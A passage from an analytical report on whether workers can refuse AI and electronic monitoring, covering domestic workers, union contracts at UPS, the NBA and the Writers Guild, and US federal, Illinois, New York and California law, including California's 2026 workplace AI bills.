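The workers had more control in their own homes, where they or their families chose the devices, but they were often unsure what the AI features did or how long the makers kept the data. They applied what they learned in their own homes to their employers' homes, and vice versa. Someone who has set up a camera at home is better placed to ask an employer which rooms the cameras cover and who can watch the recordings. Many can do little more than ask, because the employer controls the settings.

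Earlier research reviewed by He and colleagues found that device owners were more reluctant to tell domestic workers about smart devices than to tell friends or family, and that over 44% of domestic workers in Britain reported privacy problems at work. Migrant workers may depend on their employer for housing as well as pay and continued employment, and may fear retaliation. A live-in nanny who refuses a camera could therefore lose both her job and her home.

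The interviews cannot show how often that happens. Participants had to have regular contact with smart devices at work, so the study would have missed anyone who turned down a job over the cameras and either found a household without them or was out of work. The eighteen participants were recruited online and may also be more comfortable with technology than most domestic workers.

He et al. treat the agencies that place domestic workers as a privacy threat in their own right, because the agencies offered vague contracts and little training and tended to side with employers in disputes. Yet an agency deals with many households at once, so it has more bargaining power than a single nanny. It could require every household to disclose its cameras before a placement and to keep them out of the worker's bedroom. However, the household usually pays the agency's fee, which gives the agency a reason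 not to press for these terms.

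## Which union contracts let workers refuse monitoring, and do they work?

A nanny who objects to a camera can only raise it with the family that owns it, but a union can write the objection into a contract that binds an employer for years and take the employer to an outside arbitrator for breaking it. Few union contracts seem to let workers refuse monitoring. The monitoring terms that American union members report most often require the employer to announce or explain a tool, but workers must still use it. Professional basketball players can refuse some devices outright, and Hollywood writers can refuse one kind of software. UPS drivers cannot refuse individually, but their union won a ban on cameras that film drivers.

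### From notice to a right to decline

| Contract term | What the employer must do | What a worker can refuse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union or the workers about a tool or a use of data | Nothing | Film studios that license scripts to train AI |
| Consultation | Meet the union before going ahead | Nothing, though talks may delay or change the tool | New technology at UPS |
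| Limit on discipline | Not punish anyone on the tool's data alone, or at all | Nothing, but the data can do less harm | Satellite tracking at UPS |
| Ban on a device | Keep the device out, or disable it | Nobody needs to refuse | Driver-facing cameras at UPS |
| Right to decline | Accept a "no" from any worker | The device | Wearable sensors in basketball |

A right to decline is the only term that leaves the choice to each worker, but it exposes those who decline, because a manager can see who they are. A ban avoids this problem, but it also prevents drivers who would have liked the device from having it.

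Unions enforce all these terms through grievances, which are formal complaints that the employer has broken the contract. The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) sets out a typical procedure. If a first panel deadlocks, the case can go to a national committee with equal numbers from the union and the company, whose majority vote is final. If the committee deadlocks, an independent arbitrator can decide. The arbitrator must offer a hearing date within six months of getting the case, so a disputed device can stay in use for a long time.

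Arbitrators also generally expect workers to obey an order first and file a grievance afterwards, unless obeying would be dangerous. A driver who tapes over a camera that the contract forbids therefore risks discipline, even if the union would have won the case. In practice, the union challenges the camera while the driver keeps working.

Contract bans on monitoring are much easier to enforce than limits on how employers use the data. If an employer fires a worker based on data it had promised not to use, an arbitrator can reinstate the worker with back pay. But the union first has to prove that the employer relied on the data, and a manager can usually give another reason for the firing. A violation of a ban on cameras in vans is easier to prove because the union only has to show that a van has a working camera.

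### The ban on driver-facing cameras at UPS

In 2023 the Teamsters union represented about 340,000 UPS workers, and UPS carried about a quarter of US parcels, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. The workers voted to authorise a strike that June, and cameras in trucks were among their grievances. The agreement that followed runs until the end of July 2028.

The Teamsters' contract with UPS bars the company from disciplining anyone "based solely upon" satellite tracking, vehicle sensors or similar systems, unless the employee meant to defraud the company. Failing to remember exactly what the system recorded does not by itself count as dishonesty. The earlier contract stopped UPS from firing drivers on such evidence alone but allowed lesser punishments, according to *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within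 the union.

The word "solely" still lets UPS use tracking data to decide which drivers to watch. If the tracker shows a truck parked for 25 minutes away from its route, UPS cannot discipline the driver for that alone, but it can send a supervisor to watch the same street the following week and rely on what the supervisor sees. FreightWaves' *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies* quotes the union's president, Sean O'Brien, claiming that UPS "cannot use data from any type of technology to discipline drivers", but that overstates what he won on tracking data.

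His claim is closer to the truth for cameras. UPS may not install driver-facing cameras or record sound or video in the cab. If a device comes with a driver-facing camera, UPS must disable the camera and, on request, give the union evidence that it has done so. UPS may use outward-facing cameras, but not for discipline. According to Teamsters for a Democratic Union, DHL had already accepted a similar ban in a 2022 agreement covering 3,500 workers, and the UPS contract repeats its wording almost exactly.

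The contract sets no penalty for breaking these rules, but it does set one for supervisors doing work that belongs to union members. UPS must pay the affected worker double time, or quadruple time if the same supervisor does this three times in nine months. For misuse of technology, the parties acknowledge that "there have been problems", and the contract provides for a meeting about how to remedy them. The union can still file a grievance, but UPS does not know in advance what a breach would cost, and it may cost very little.

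Despite the ban, UPS may use driver-facing sensors that sound an alert when a driver seems distracted. In December 2025 the World Socialist Web Site (2025), which is hostile to the union's leadership, argued that the alert system in UPS trucks, made by Lytx, breaks the ban. It quoted an assurance that the alert data are "not available in the Lytx portal", so managers cannot see them. It objected that a device cannot detect distraction without watching the driver and using AI to interpret the sensor data.

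That is probably true, but it does not settle the case, because the contract expressly allows sensors to do this. A stronger objection is that the contract may allow alerts only during training or a trial period. It lets UPS use the sensors to trigger alerts and to identify drivers who need coaching "during" initial training or a 30-day trial period. If "during" applies only to the coaching, UPS can install the alerts for everyone. If it applies to both, an alert in the truck of a driver with twenty years' service is a breach. The Teamsters (2023) told members that UPS would use the sensors only to train new drivers, which supports the second reading. Teamsters for a Democratic Union told them that the sensors would alert drivers to distraction and send managers nothing, which fits the first. An arbitrator could reasonably accept either reading.

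If the assurance about the data is true, experienced UPS drivers have an assistant that warns them without reporting them, which Amazon's drivers lack. New drivers have less protection. Managers can use the sensors to decide whom to coach, and a sensor reading can be one reason, though not the only one, for rejecting someone in the trial period.

The contract also requires UPS to give the union written details of a technological change and then meet with the union to discuss the effects. UPS may not go ahead until it has done both, except in an emergency. The union cannot veto the change, though it can take unresolved issues to the grievance committee.

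### Basketball players and wearable sensors

The National Basketball Association (NBA) and its players' union first agreed on rules for wearable devices in the contract that took effect in 2017. Players had reason to worry about how teams would use the data. Michele Roberts, who then led the union, said that people were judging players' potential based on how they interpreted the data, according to Fox Sports' *In new CBA, NBA, players create a path forward for wearable technology*.

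The NBA's *Article 22 Player Health and Wellness* contains the current rules for wearable devices that measure movement, such as jumps and acceleration, or the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. A team may ask players to wear an approved device in practice but not in games. It must first give the player a confidential written explanation of what the device measures, what each measurement means and how the player would benefit. The player can decline or stop at any time, and can see all the data the device collects.

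A joint committee, with three members each from the league and the players' union, approves the devices and sets security standards for the data. Both sides hired experts to test the devices' accuracy and agreed in advance that teams may use only the measurements that passed. Amazon's drivers have no comparable process, and they find out about a camera's errors from their weekly scores.

Under the most important rule, teams may use the data for health, performance and tactics, but not in contract talks, trades or decisions to release a player. An arbitrator can fine a team up to $250,000 for breaking this rule. Because nobody may mention the data in contract talks, a very fit player gains nothing there by sharing them, so a player who declines looks less suspicious. Players therefore face much less of the pressure that would push van drivers to share their camera records once the best drivers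 had done so.

Players can still feel pressure to accept tracking. Sports Business Daily's *The Delicate Balance of Incorporating Player Tracking Data Into the NBA* (2017), commenting on the original clause, questioned whether players would feel able to use their right to refuse. A star can ignore a coach's request more safely than a newcomer hoping for a second contract. Teams may also use the data for tactics, so a coach can bench a player whose data suggest fatigue, and less playing time can lead to a smaller contract later. The fine is small beside contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and a manager who has seen the data in training cannot forget them during negotiations.

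The right to decline also covers only devices that players wear. If the NBA asks, players must take part in up to four biomechanics assessments a season, and the league only has to consult the union before starting such a programme. Cameras in NBA arenas have tracked every player's movements since 2013.

### Writers and AI software

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers in the United States, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before that year's negotiations, and AI was one of the causes of the strike, as Henerson (2026) recounts in the Guild's magazine. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a company may not make a writer use AI that generates written material "as a condition of employment" (WGA, 2023). Writers who want to use such AI need the company's consent.

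This right to refuse an assistant protects writers from monitoring only indirectly, since software that a writer never opens cannot log how the writer works. The same paragraph lets a company require AI that does not write, such as a plagiarism checker, so a studio can insist on software that judges a script. For most workers who object to monitoring assistants, the opposite rule would be more useful, because it would let them refuse software that judges their work but not software that helps them do it.

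The 2026 agreement left these protections in place, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Its one addition on AI concerns training. In 2023 the Guild demanded that companies not use writers' work to train AI at all, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. It won only a clause that reserved both sides' legal rights. Under the 2026 agreement, a company that licenses scripts for AI training must tell the Guild in writing and, if the Guild asks, meet it to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The agreement does not let the Guild veto a licence or guarantee writers a share (WGA, 2026).

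Even the notice requirement applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system that is open to the public. A studio that trained its own internal model on the same scripts would not have to tell the Guild under this clause. The Guild's main aim in 2026 was to rescue its health fund, and 90% of those who voted approved the deal. The deal runs until May 2030, so the Guild may not get another chance to negotiate a training ban for more than three years.

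The Guild has also told its members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, which the contract does not mention. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance updated in November, advises writers to say no if a company asks for it, because a transcript amounts to free written material. A transcription tool helps the people in the meeting but also records the writer, so it is closer to a monitoring assistant than the software in the 2023 clause. The advice cannot bind a studio, but a writer who declines can now point to it, and the studio learns little about that writer from the refusal.

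### Why these workers won and most have not

Basketball teams and studios could accept a refusal without disrupting the work. A player can practise without a heart-rate sensor and a writer can write without ChatGPT, but a warehouse picker cannot work without the scanner. Studios also had a reason to be cautious about AI, because American copyright law does not protect material that AI generates without human authorship. The contract lets companies reject AI use that could weaken their copyright.

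NBA players and Guild writers are also hard to replace. The NBA has about 450 players, all in one bargaining unit, and the Guild's contract covers the major studios, so a studio cannot easily hire experienced writers outside it. Individual UPS drivers are easier to replace, but a strike by all of them would have stopped UPS deliveries nationwide. This difference may explain why UPS drivers won a rule that covers all of them, while basketball players won a right that each player can use.

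Many workers cannot bargain with the company that chooses the tool. In 2023, 84 drivers and dispatchers at an Amazon contractor in Palmdale, California, joined the Teamsters and reached an agreement with the contractor. Amazon said it did not employ the drivers. It ended its contract with the firm, saying it had already decided to do so because of poor performance. Even if the contractor had agreed to everything the drivers wanted, it could not have changed how Amazon's cameras scored them.

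### What union members report

There is no official count of how many contracts limit monitoring. The best estimate comes from a Washington Center for Equitable Growth survey by Hertel-Fernandez, for which YouGov interviewed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. He asked whether their contract required the employer to do any of six things, such as give notice of electronic monitoring or let workers correct the data.

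| What members said about their contract | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one of the six terms | 38% |
| Notice before new monitoring tools | 23% |
| An explanation of how the employer will use the data | 18% |
| Each of the other four terms | roughly 12–18% |
| Did not know | 42% |

The survey mostly measures the weaker terms. Its list did not include device bans or a right to decline, so it cannot show how many members could refuse monitoring.

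Hertel-Fernandez expected newer contracts to contain more of these terms, but found the reverse. Among members who remembered when their union last negotiated, 51% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a term, compared with 23% for 2022 and 36% for 2024 and 2025. The oldest group had only 158 people, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, there is no sign in these figures that unions are catching up with the technology.

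The terms also seem scarce in some places where workers need them. Retail workers report a lot of monitoring, but retail union members were among the least likely to report a term. Among members of the United Food and Commercial Workers, a large grocery store union, 22% reported one, though only 56 took part. Members were about seven percentage points more likely to report a term if their union had prepared to strike, and the difference was about the same if it had invited members to bargaining sessions.

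The survey had no question about whether employers kept their promises, so it provides little direct evidence on enforcement. When asked whether they had "meaningful input" into how their employer used technology, 38% of members agreed and 34% disagreed, and the most common single answer was "strongly disagree". Members who reported a monitoring term rated their input about one point higher on a five-point scale, or three-quarters of a point after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for their industry, union and background.

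The difference is large, but the contract terms may not have caused it. A union strong enough to win these terms may also give its members more influence in other ways, and members who feel involved may be more likely to have read the contract. Advance notice, explanation, access to data and the right to correct it were all associated with a greater sense of influence, but limits on collection and the right to dispute decisions were not. Members may value those two only when something goes wrong.

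These answers are all members' beliefs about their contracts, and Hertel-Fernandez did not check them against the contracts. Some of the 42% who did not know must have had a term without realising it, and other members may have reported terms that do not exist. A term still helps members less if they do not know about it, because a worker who has never heard of a right to dispute a score is unlikely to use it.

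### How few workers this reaches

Union members made up 9.9% of American employees in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unions represented 11.1%, since some contracts also cover non-members. These rates rarely change by more than a few tenths of a point in a year. In the private sector, where most of the employers in these examples operate, membership is around six percent, according to the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024).

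If 38% of union members have a contract term on monitoring, they make up about 4 in every 100 American employees. Even if everyone who answered "don't know" had one too, the figure would be about 8 in 100. Most of these terms would give workers information but no way to refuse.

The Center, based at Harvard Law School, proposes that workers without a union elect an "AI impact monitor", who would get paid time for training and could demand explanations from managers. That would help with information and appeals, but without a contract the monitor could not make an employer remove a camera. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief from a think tank close to the unions, instead recommends that Congress make it easier to organise and bargain. The employer's legal duty to bargain already gives unions some power over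 new technology, but only where workers have a union.

### Do these clauses block safety tools?

Employers' most serious objection is that such terms keep useful safety technology away from workers. The clearest example is in basketball, where the NBA wants to require wearables in games as part of a shared aim to protect players' health and reduce injuries. The union would accept them only if they were voluntary and the two sides changed the rules on commercial use of the data. Until they agree, no player may wear one in a game, even by choice. This may be depriving some players of useful warnings, although the contract contains no estimate of how many injuries game-day sensors would prevent.

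How much the UPS contract's limits on monitoring reduce safety depends on whether the benefit comes from the alert or the coaching. On one reading of the contract, UPS can still use the alert, which may be enough to help drowsy drivers. But the trial by Bell and colleagues suggests that reducing risky driving takes coaching, and the contract stops UPS from using its sensors to coach drivers after their first month. UPS can still coach drivers with clips from the outward-facing camera, but these would show a driver following too closely and not one looking at a phone.

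The limits on discipline are better justified. Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, found that monitoring meant to support workers had no apparent link with poor health and well-being, while monitoring meant to discipline them was strongly linked with it. This is a correlation, and employers who punish workers may also treat them badly in other ways. Still, the finding supports letting an employer keep a tool while restricting how managers use it, which ITIF, the industry's own think tank, also recommends.

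The UPS contract is hardest to defend where it bars the company from disciplining drivers based on clear video of dangerous driving. If an outward-facing camera shows a driver running a red light and nearly hitting a child, UPS would still need a witness or a police report to discipline the driver. The union could give up this protection for a few dangerous acts and keep it for everything else.

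## When does United States law let a worker refuse?

American workers without a union contract can refuse monitoring only where a statute or a court protects them. A private employer may generally require its staff to work under a camera, carry a scanner or wear a recording headset. It may dismiss anyone who refuses, because at-will employment allows dismissal for almost any reason. The exceptions are narrow, and several protect workers from one use of the data but don't let them refuse the device.

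Federal wiretap law rarely helps a worker refuse monitoring. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids intercepting calls and messages unless one party consents. Courts may infer consent when a worker keeps using a phone after learning that the employer records it. In *Watkins v. L. M. Berry* (1983), decided under an earlier version of the law, a federal appeals court held that an employee who had agreed to monitoring of her sales calls had not consented to monitoring of her personal calls. Her employer could still monitor her sales calls, but could listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it was personal.

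### Lie detectors

Workers have the clearest federal right to refuse a monitoring device when that device is a polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and sweating so that an examiner can infer whether someone is lying. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, found little evidence that polygraphs worked for screening employees, though many companies used them for this purpose.

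The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing a worker who refuses one. Workers can sue, and they cannot sign the protection away in advance. Under a similar law, a form like the one Amazon gave its drivers in 2021 would have no legal effect. The Act exempts government employers and lets private ones ask for a polygraph in a few situations, such as when investigating a theft. Even then, an employer may not dismiss someone only for refusing.

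The Act also covers any similar device that supports an opinion about a person's honesty, so it might apply to software that claims to detect lying from a voice or face. In 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant pursue a similar claim under a Massachusetts law against the pharmacy chain CVS, over recorded interviews that software had scored. No federal law gives private-sector workers a comparable right to refuse cameras, scanners or headsets.

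### Protesting together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which Meta's petitioners cited, protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had illegally fired seven machinists without a union who walked out of a Baltimore workshop because it was bitterly cold. The law protected the men even though they had not first asked the company to fix the heating. Employees who walked out together over a camera could argue that it protects them too.

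The National Labor Relations Act protects workers who strike better than workers who stay on the job but refuse to be monitored. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, generally does not protect employees who do only part of their job. Ten drivers who strike over the cameras in their vans are therefore probably safe from being fired, but ten who keep delivering with tape over the lenses probably are not. This is awkward because the second group is willing to make all the deliveries.

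Strikers also risk losing their jobs. An employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, and then has to offer the strikers their jobs back only as places open up. If an employer illegally fires someone, the Board can order it to reinstate them with back pay, minus what they earned elsewhere, but can't fine it. A worker who objects alone, without trying to involve colleagues, usually has no protection. The Act also excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers and people who work in someone's home, so nannies and cleaners whose employers monitor them with cameras at home cannot use it.

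### Bargaining over hidden cameras

When workers do have a union, the employer must bargain with it before changing working conditions. The Board applied this duty to hidden cameras in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), after an employee found one in an air vent in a men's restroom. The company argued that it needed cameras to investigate theft and misconduct. The Board compared the cameras to drug tests and polygraphs, which employers already had to bargain over, and ordered the company to negotiate.

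Even when an employer must bargain with a union, it can usually go ahead with its plan if talks reach a genuine deadlock. The union may also have given up its right to bargain over the matter in an earlier contract.

The remedy can also be weak. The brewer Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in a rooftop room where employees took breaks, and disciplined 16 of them for misconduct the cameras recorded. In 2004 the Board found that the company should have bargained with the union first, but it left the discipline in place because the workers had broken the rules. After an appeals court asked it to reconsider, the Board upheld the discipline again in 2007.

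In October 2022 the Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a much broader protection in a memo. The general counsel chooses which cases to bring before the Board, which then decides them. She urged the Board to presume that an employer breaks the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organising or protesting. An employer could rebut this by showing that its business need outweighed the harm. Even then, it would ordinarily have to tell employees what technology it used, why, and what it did with the data.

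The Board never adopted Abruzzo's proposed test, and William Cowen, the acting general counsel under President Trump, withdrew the memo in February 2025. Older law still forbids employers to spy on union activity. The test would have made some monitoring illegal and required employers to disclose much of the rest, but individual workers still could not have refused the monitoring that remained legal.

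### Medical data and religious objections

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers with 15 or more staff from requiring employees to take a medical examination, or asking them whether they have a disability, unless the examination or question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employees without a disability can also invoke this rule.

In December 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, applied the rule to wearable devices in a fact sheet. Using a device that measures blood pressure, tracks the eyes or reads brain activity may count as a medical examination, so an employer needs a good reason to require it. A trucking company could probably justify an eye tracker that detects drowsiness, but an office would struggle to justify using the same tracker to check whether its accountants were concentrating.

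The fact sheet does not bind courts or employers. The EEOC's leadership changed a month after the fact sheet came out, and the agency soon took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website. Whatever happens to the fact sheet, only Congress can remove the limit in the Act.

Workers can also ask to be excused. An employer must reasonably accommodate an employee's disability unless doing so would cause undue hardship, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 creates a similar duty for religious beliefs. A call-centre agent with Parkinson's disease could ask her employer not to rate the emotion in her voice.

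Beverly Butcher, a West Virginia coal miner, won one of the strongest cases for refusing a device. He had worked at a Consol Energy mine for more than 35 years when the company introduced a hand scanner to record attendance. Butcher, an evangelical Christian, believed that using it would mark him as a follower of the Antichrist. The company proposed that he scan his left hand, reasoning that the Bible places the mark on the right, but it let two workers with injured hands type a number on a keypad instead. Butcher retired, and the EEOC sued on his behalf. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that gave him about $587,000.

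The keypad was a major reason the case succeeded, because it showed that the company could record attendance without scanning everyone's hand. The British regulator reasoned similarly about Serco's cards and fobs. But a miner who simply disliked having his hand scanned would have lost, because these laws protect only particular reasons for refusing. A worker who relies on them has to reveal a faith or a diagnosis that the employer may not have known about. That is a lot to disclose to protect one's privacy, and at least one person in Chowdhary and colleagues' focus groups would not have done it.

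### When a penalty makes a programme involuntary

The disabilities law does allow medical questions in a voluntary health programme, which raises the problem West Virginia's teachers faced with Go365. In 2016 the EEOC decided that a programme was still voluntary if declining it cost an employee no more than 30% of the price of individual health insurance. On a plan costing $6,000 a year, an employer could charge an employee up to $1,800 for declining to share medical information.

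AARP, which represents older Americans, sued, arguing that many people could not afford the penalty for refusing. In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), Judge John Bates ruled that the agency had not justified its 30% limit. It had borrowed the figure from health insurance rules with a different purpose, and had not properly considered whether the penalty would put pressure on people with low incomes. Bates later struck down the limit, effective at the start of 2019.

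He did not say what the limit should have been. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only trivial rewards, such as a water bottle, but withdrew the proposal within weeks. That left employers and workers without a clear limit above which a charge becomes coercion.

Yale University charged some unionised employees $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, if they stayed out of its wellness programme. Employees sued in 2019, and in 2022 Yale agreed to pay $1.29 million and suspend the charge. The EEOC's old limit would have permitted that charge on any health plan costing more than about $4,300. Because the case ended in a settlement, it created no rule for other employers.

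This law concerns medical information, so it does not protect a driver who loses a bonus over a camera or a freelancer who loses payment protection by turning off a screenshot program. But Bates's reasoning about people with low incomes would apply well to both.

### Signing in Illinois, being told in New York

Illinois has the country's strongest law on biometric data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company that wants a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan must first explain in writing what it will collect, why, and for how long. It must also obtain a "written release".

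The Act defines a written release as informed consent for most people, but for employees the definition includes "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". An employer can therefore tell its staff to sign or leave, and the signatures of those who stay will satisfy the law. Amazon's "condition" of delivering packages fits this definition closely.

Illinois workers can sue an employer that collects biometric data such as fingerprints without their consent. They can recover $1,000 for each careless violation or $5,000 for each reckless or deliberate one, without proving harm. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had collected fingerprints from 45,600 truck drivers without the required consent. The judge set damages at $228 million, and BNSF later settled for $75 million. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one payment, however many times the company scanned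 them.

BNSF could have avoided the case by using a consent form. Some employers may use key cards instead to avoid such damages, which would help workers who dislike the scans. But an employer that does the paperwork correctly can still require everyone to use the scanner.

New York requires less of employers. Since May 2022, a private employer that monitors phone calls, email or internet use must tell new employees in writing, get them to acknowledge the notice and post it where staff can see it. The attorney general can fine an employer $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Workers cannot sue under the law, and it does not cover cameras or location tracking. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

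Employees who acknowledge the notice are not agreeing to be monitored, and they cannot opt out by objecting. The notice is still useful because workers can bargain or protest over a tool only if they know it exists.

### California's laws of September 2026

California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on AI at work. Unions had sought nine AI bills and had said the outcome would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of them, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Four of the new laws relate to AI assistants that monitor workers.

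| Law | What it restricts | Takes effect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Mainly automated discipline and dismissal | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation |
| AB 1883 | AI that infers emotions or collects neural data | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 per violation |
| AB 1331 | Monitoring in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 per violation |
| AB 1979 | AI advice in patient care | 1 January 2027 | No fine of its own; licensing boards can act |

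Only SB 947 sets its own starting date. California bills without one normally take effect on the following 1 January (GovBuddy, *AB 1331*, 2026).

### A person must check the machine before a dismissal

SB 947 forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. The reviewer can use the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee gets a written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of the data the system used. An employer may never use an automated system to break labour or civil rights laws, to infer a protected status such as religion or disability, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal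 rights.

SB 947 gives workers some strong protections. The human reviewer's finding binds the employer, so the reviewer can overrule the software, as real human review requires. In court, once someone shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, also defines an employer as anyone who directly or indirectly controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions. That might include Amazon, which scores drivers employed by its contractors, but a court would have to decide.

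The largest gap is that the duties to check a result and notify the employee apply only to discipline and dismissal. A driver who loses a bonus because of a camera score, or a cashier who loses shifts because of a friendliness score, may not be covered unless a court treats the loss as discipline. The law also does not define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to describe the software's score as one factor among several.

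Corroboration may also be weak, because the reviewer can rely on the same data that produced the result. A reviewer should do this with a van camera, since the clip may show another car cutting in. But in a warehouse, a manager could check a picker's low rate against the scans behind it and confirm the calculation without learning why the picker was slow. The law does not require the manager to ask, and the picker gets the notice only after the employer has decided.

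Earlier drafts of the bill gave workers more. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a worker's own right to sue and replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with only a description of it. They also dropped "deactivation", the term for cutting off a gig worker's account, and changed "worker" to "employee" in most places. Ride-hailing drivers whom the law treats as independent contractors probably get nothing from the bill.

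Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A separate California law lets employees sue for some labour penalties on the state's behalf, and SB 947 does not rule out such suits. At a $500 penalty for each, an employer that dismissed 100 people without a proper check might owe $50,000, a small sum for a large company. A court could add punitive damages and legal fees. Unions can waive the whole law in a contract that protects members from algorithmic management in some other way.

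SB 947 gives workers no right to refuse the tool, but it expressly leaves in place separate California regulations that come closer. Starting in January 2027, those regulations, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, require larger businesses to let people, including employees, opt out of technology that makes important decisions about them without real human involvement. An employer can avoid offering the opt-out by letting workers appeal to a person with authority to change the decision. The rules also exempt many tools that assign work or set pay. A worker who opts out avoids only the automated decision, and the employer can keep recording.

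### Emotions and brain signals

AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The law makes no exception for employees who agree, so workers do not have to refuse and managers cannot find out who would have. This is close to the ban on emotion tracking that De Stefano wanted.

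Much depends on what counts as an emotional state, which the law does not define. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanence, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her to struggle with technology that scores her empathy. Her employer could argue that the software rates how she sounds, not how she feels. Burger King could make a stronger version of that argument about counting "please" and "thank you", but it will be harder to make if its system begins to judge tone.

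The law's safety provision is also unclear. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could exempt every safety tool, including a cap that reads a driver's brain waves to detect drowsiness, or only safety tools that make no inferences about emotions or neural data. The April version of the bill clearly meant the second, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, because it protected safety tools only if their AI made no such inferences. The final wording, given in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), no longer states that condition clearly. The April version had also banned inferences from the way a person walks.

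It is not settled who can sue under the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that a Senate committee removed workers' right to sue. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), published a week after the Senate vote, still described that right as part of the bill. The hospital association seems to be correct, since the enforcement section names only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. But a clause on penalties still refers to an employee recovering one, and lawyers will probably argue about that clause.

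### The right to leave a device outside the bathroom

Of the four laws, only AB 1331 expressly gives workers the right to put a device down. It lets employees leave surveillance tools behind when they enter a workplace bathroom and bars employers from monitoring them there. California already banned audio and video recording in restrooms, so the new law mainly affects headsets, location trackers and similar devices.

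Even this right has exceptions. It does not apply to employees whom the law requires to stay available during breaks. An employer may require a badge or personal alarm for identification or safety, as long as the device has no AI and cannot detect sound or video. An employer may also use its tools to check when someone enters and leaves, so a manager can still learn how long each visit took.

An employer does not break the law if the employee "voluntarily chooses" to bring the device in. A restaurant worker on a busy shift may keep the headset on to avoid annoying the manager, and the restaurant could call that voluntary.

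The bill was originally much broader. The 2025 version would have let workers leave tracking devices behind when they were off duty or went into break rooms or cafeterias, according to *12 California Bills Employers Should Watch as State Lawmakers Sign Off* (2025) by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers.

### Clinicians who disagree with the software

AB 1979 requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can use their own professional judgment when AI advises on a patient's care. It also bars them from letting AI perform a clinical task that legally requires a licence. A nurse can disagree with a recommendation, but she may still have to use the system that produced it. The law does not stop a hospital from recording how often she disagrees.

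GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) shows that the new section on clinical AI does not ban retaliation. A companion bill, AB 2575, would have banned it. The bill would have let workers who were punished for using their judgment complain to the Labor Commissioner, according to CalMatters (2026). It would also have stopped a hospital from avoiding liability for a harmful AI recommendation by blaming the clinician who failed to override it.

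Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed the others. According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards outside the office's expertise. The concern is fair, because a hospital accused of retaliation will often reply that the nurse's decision was bad medicine. Legislators could have addressed it by having a licensing board advise on the medical question. Without the bill's protection, the law supports a nurse's clinical decision to override the software, but her job is less certain to be protected.

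### What the Chamber of Commerce objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It had also opposed SB 7, an earlier version. CalChamber (2025) put the cost of that bill at up to $1 billion and complained that its definition of an automated system covered even the simplest scheduling software. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025 for similar reasons. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools, HR Dive reported.

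SB 947 addresses much of this criticism. SB 7 also regulated hiring and promotion, while SB 947's review and notice duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. An employer has to notify only employees it has disciplined or dismissed mainly because of an automated result. Most employers already look at a file before firing someone, so the added cost should be far below the Chamber's figure for SB 7. The objection to the definition is stronger, because the definition still includes any scoring tool built on "data analytics". A small business may not realise that its attendance software is covered until it has dismissed somebody for a poor score.

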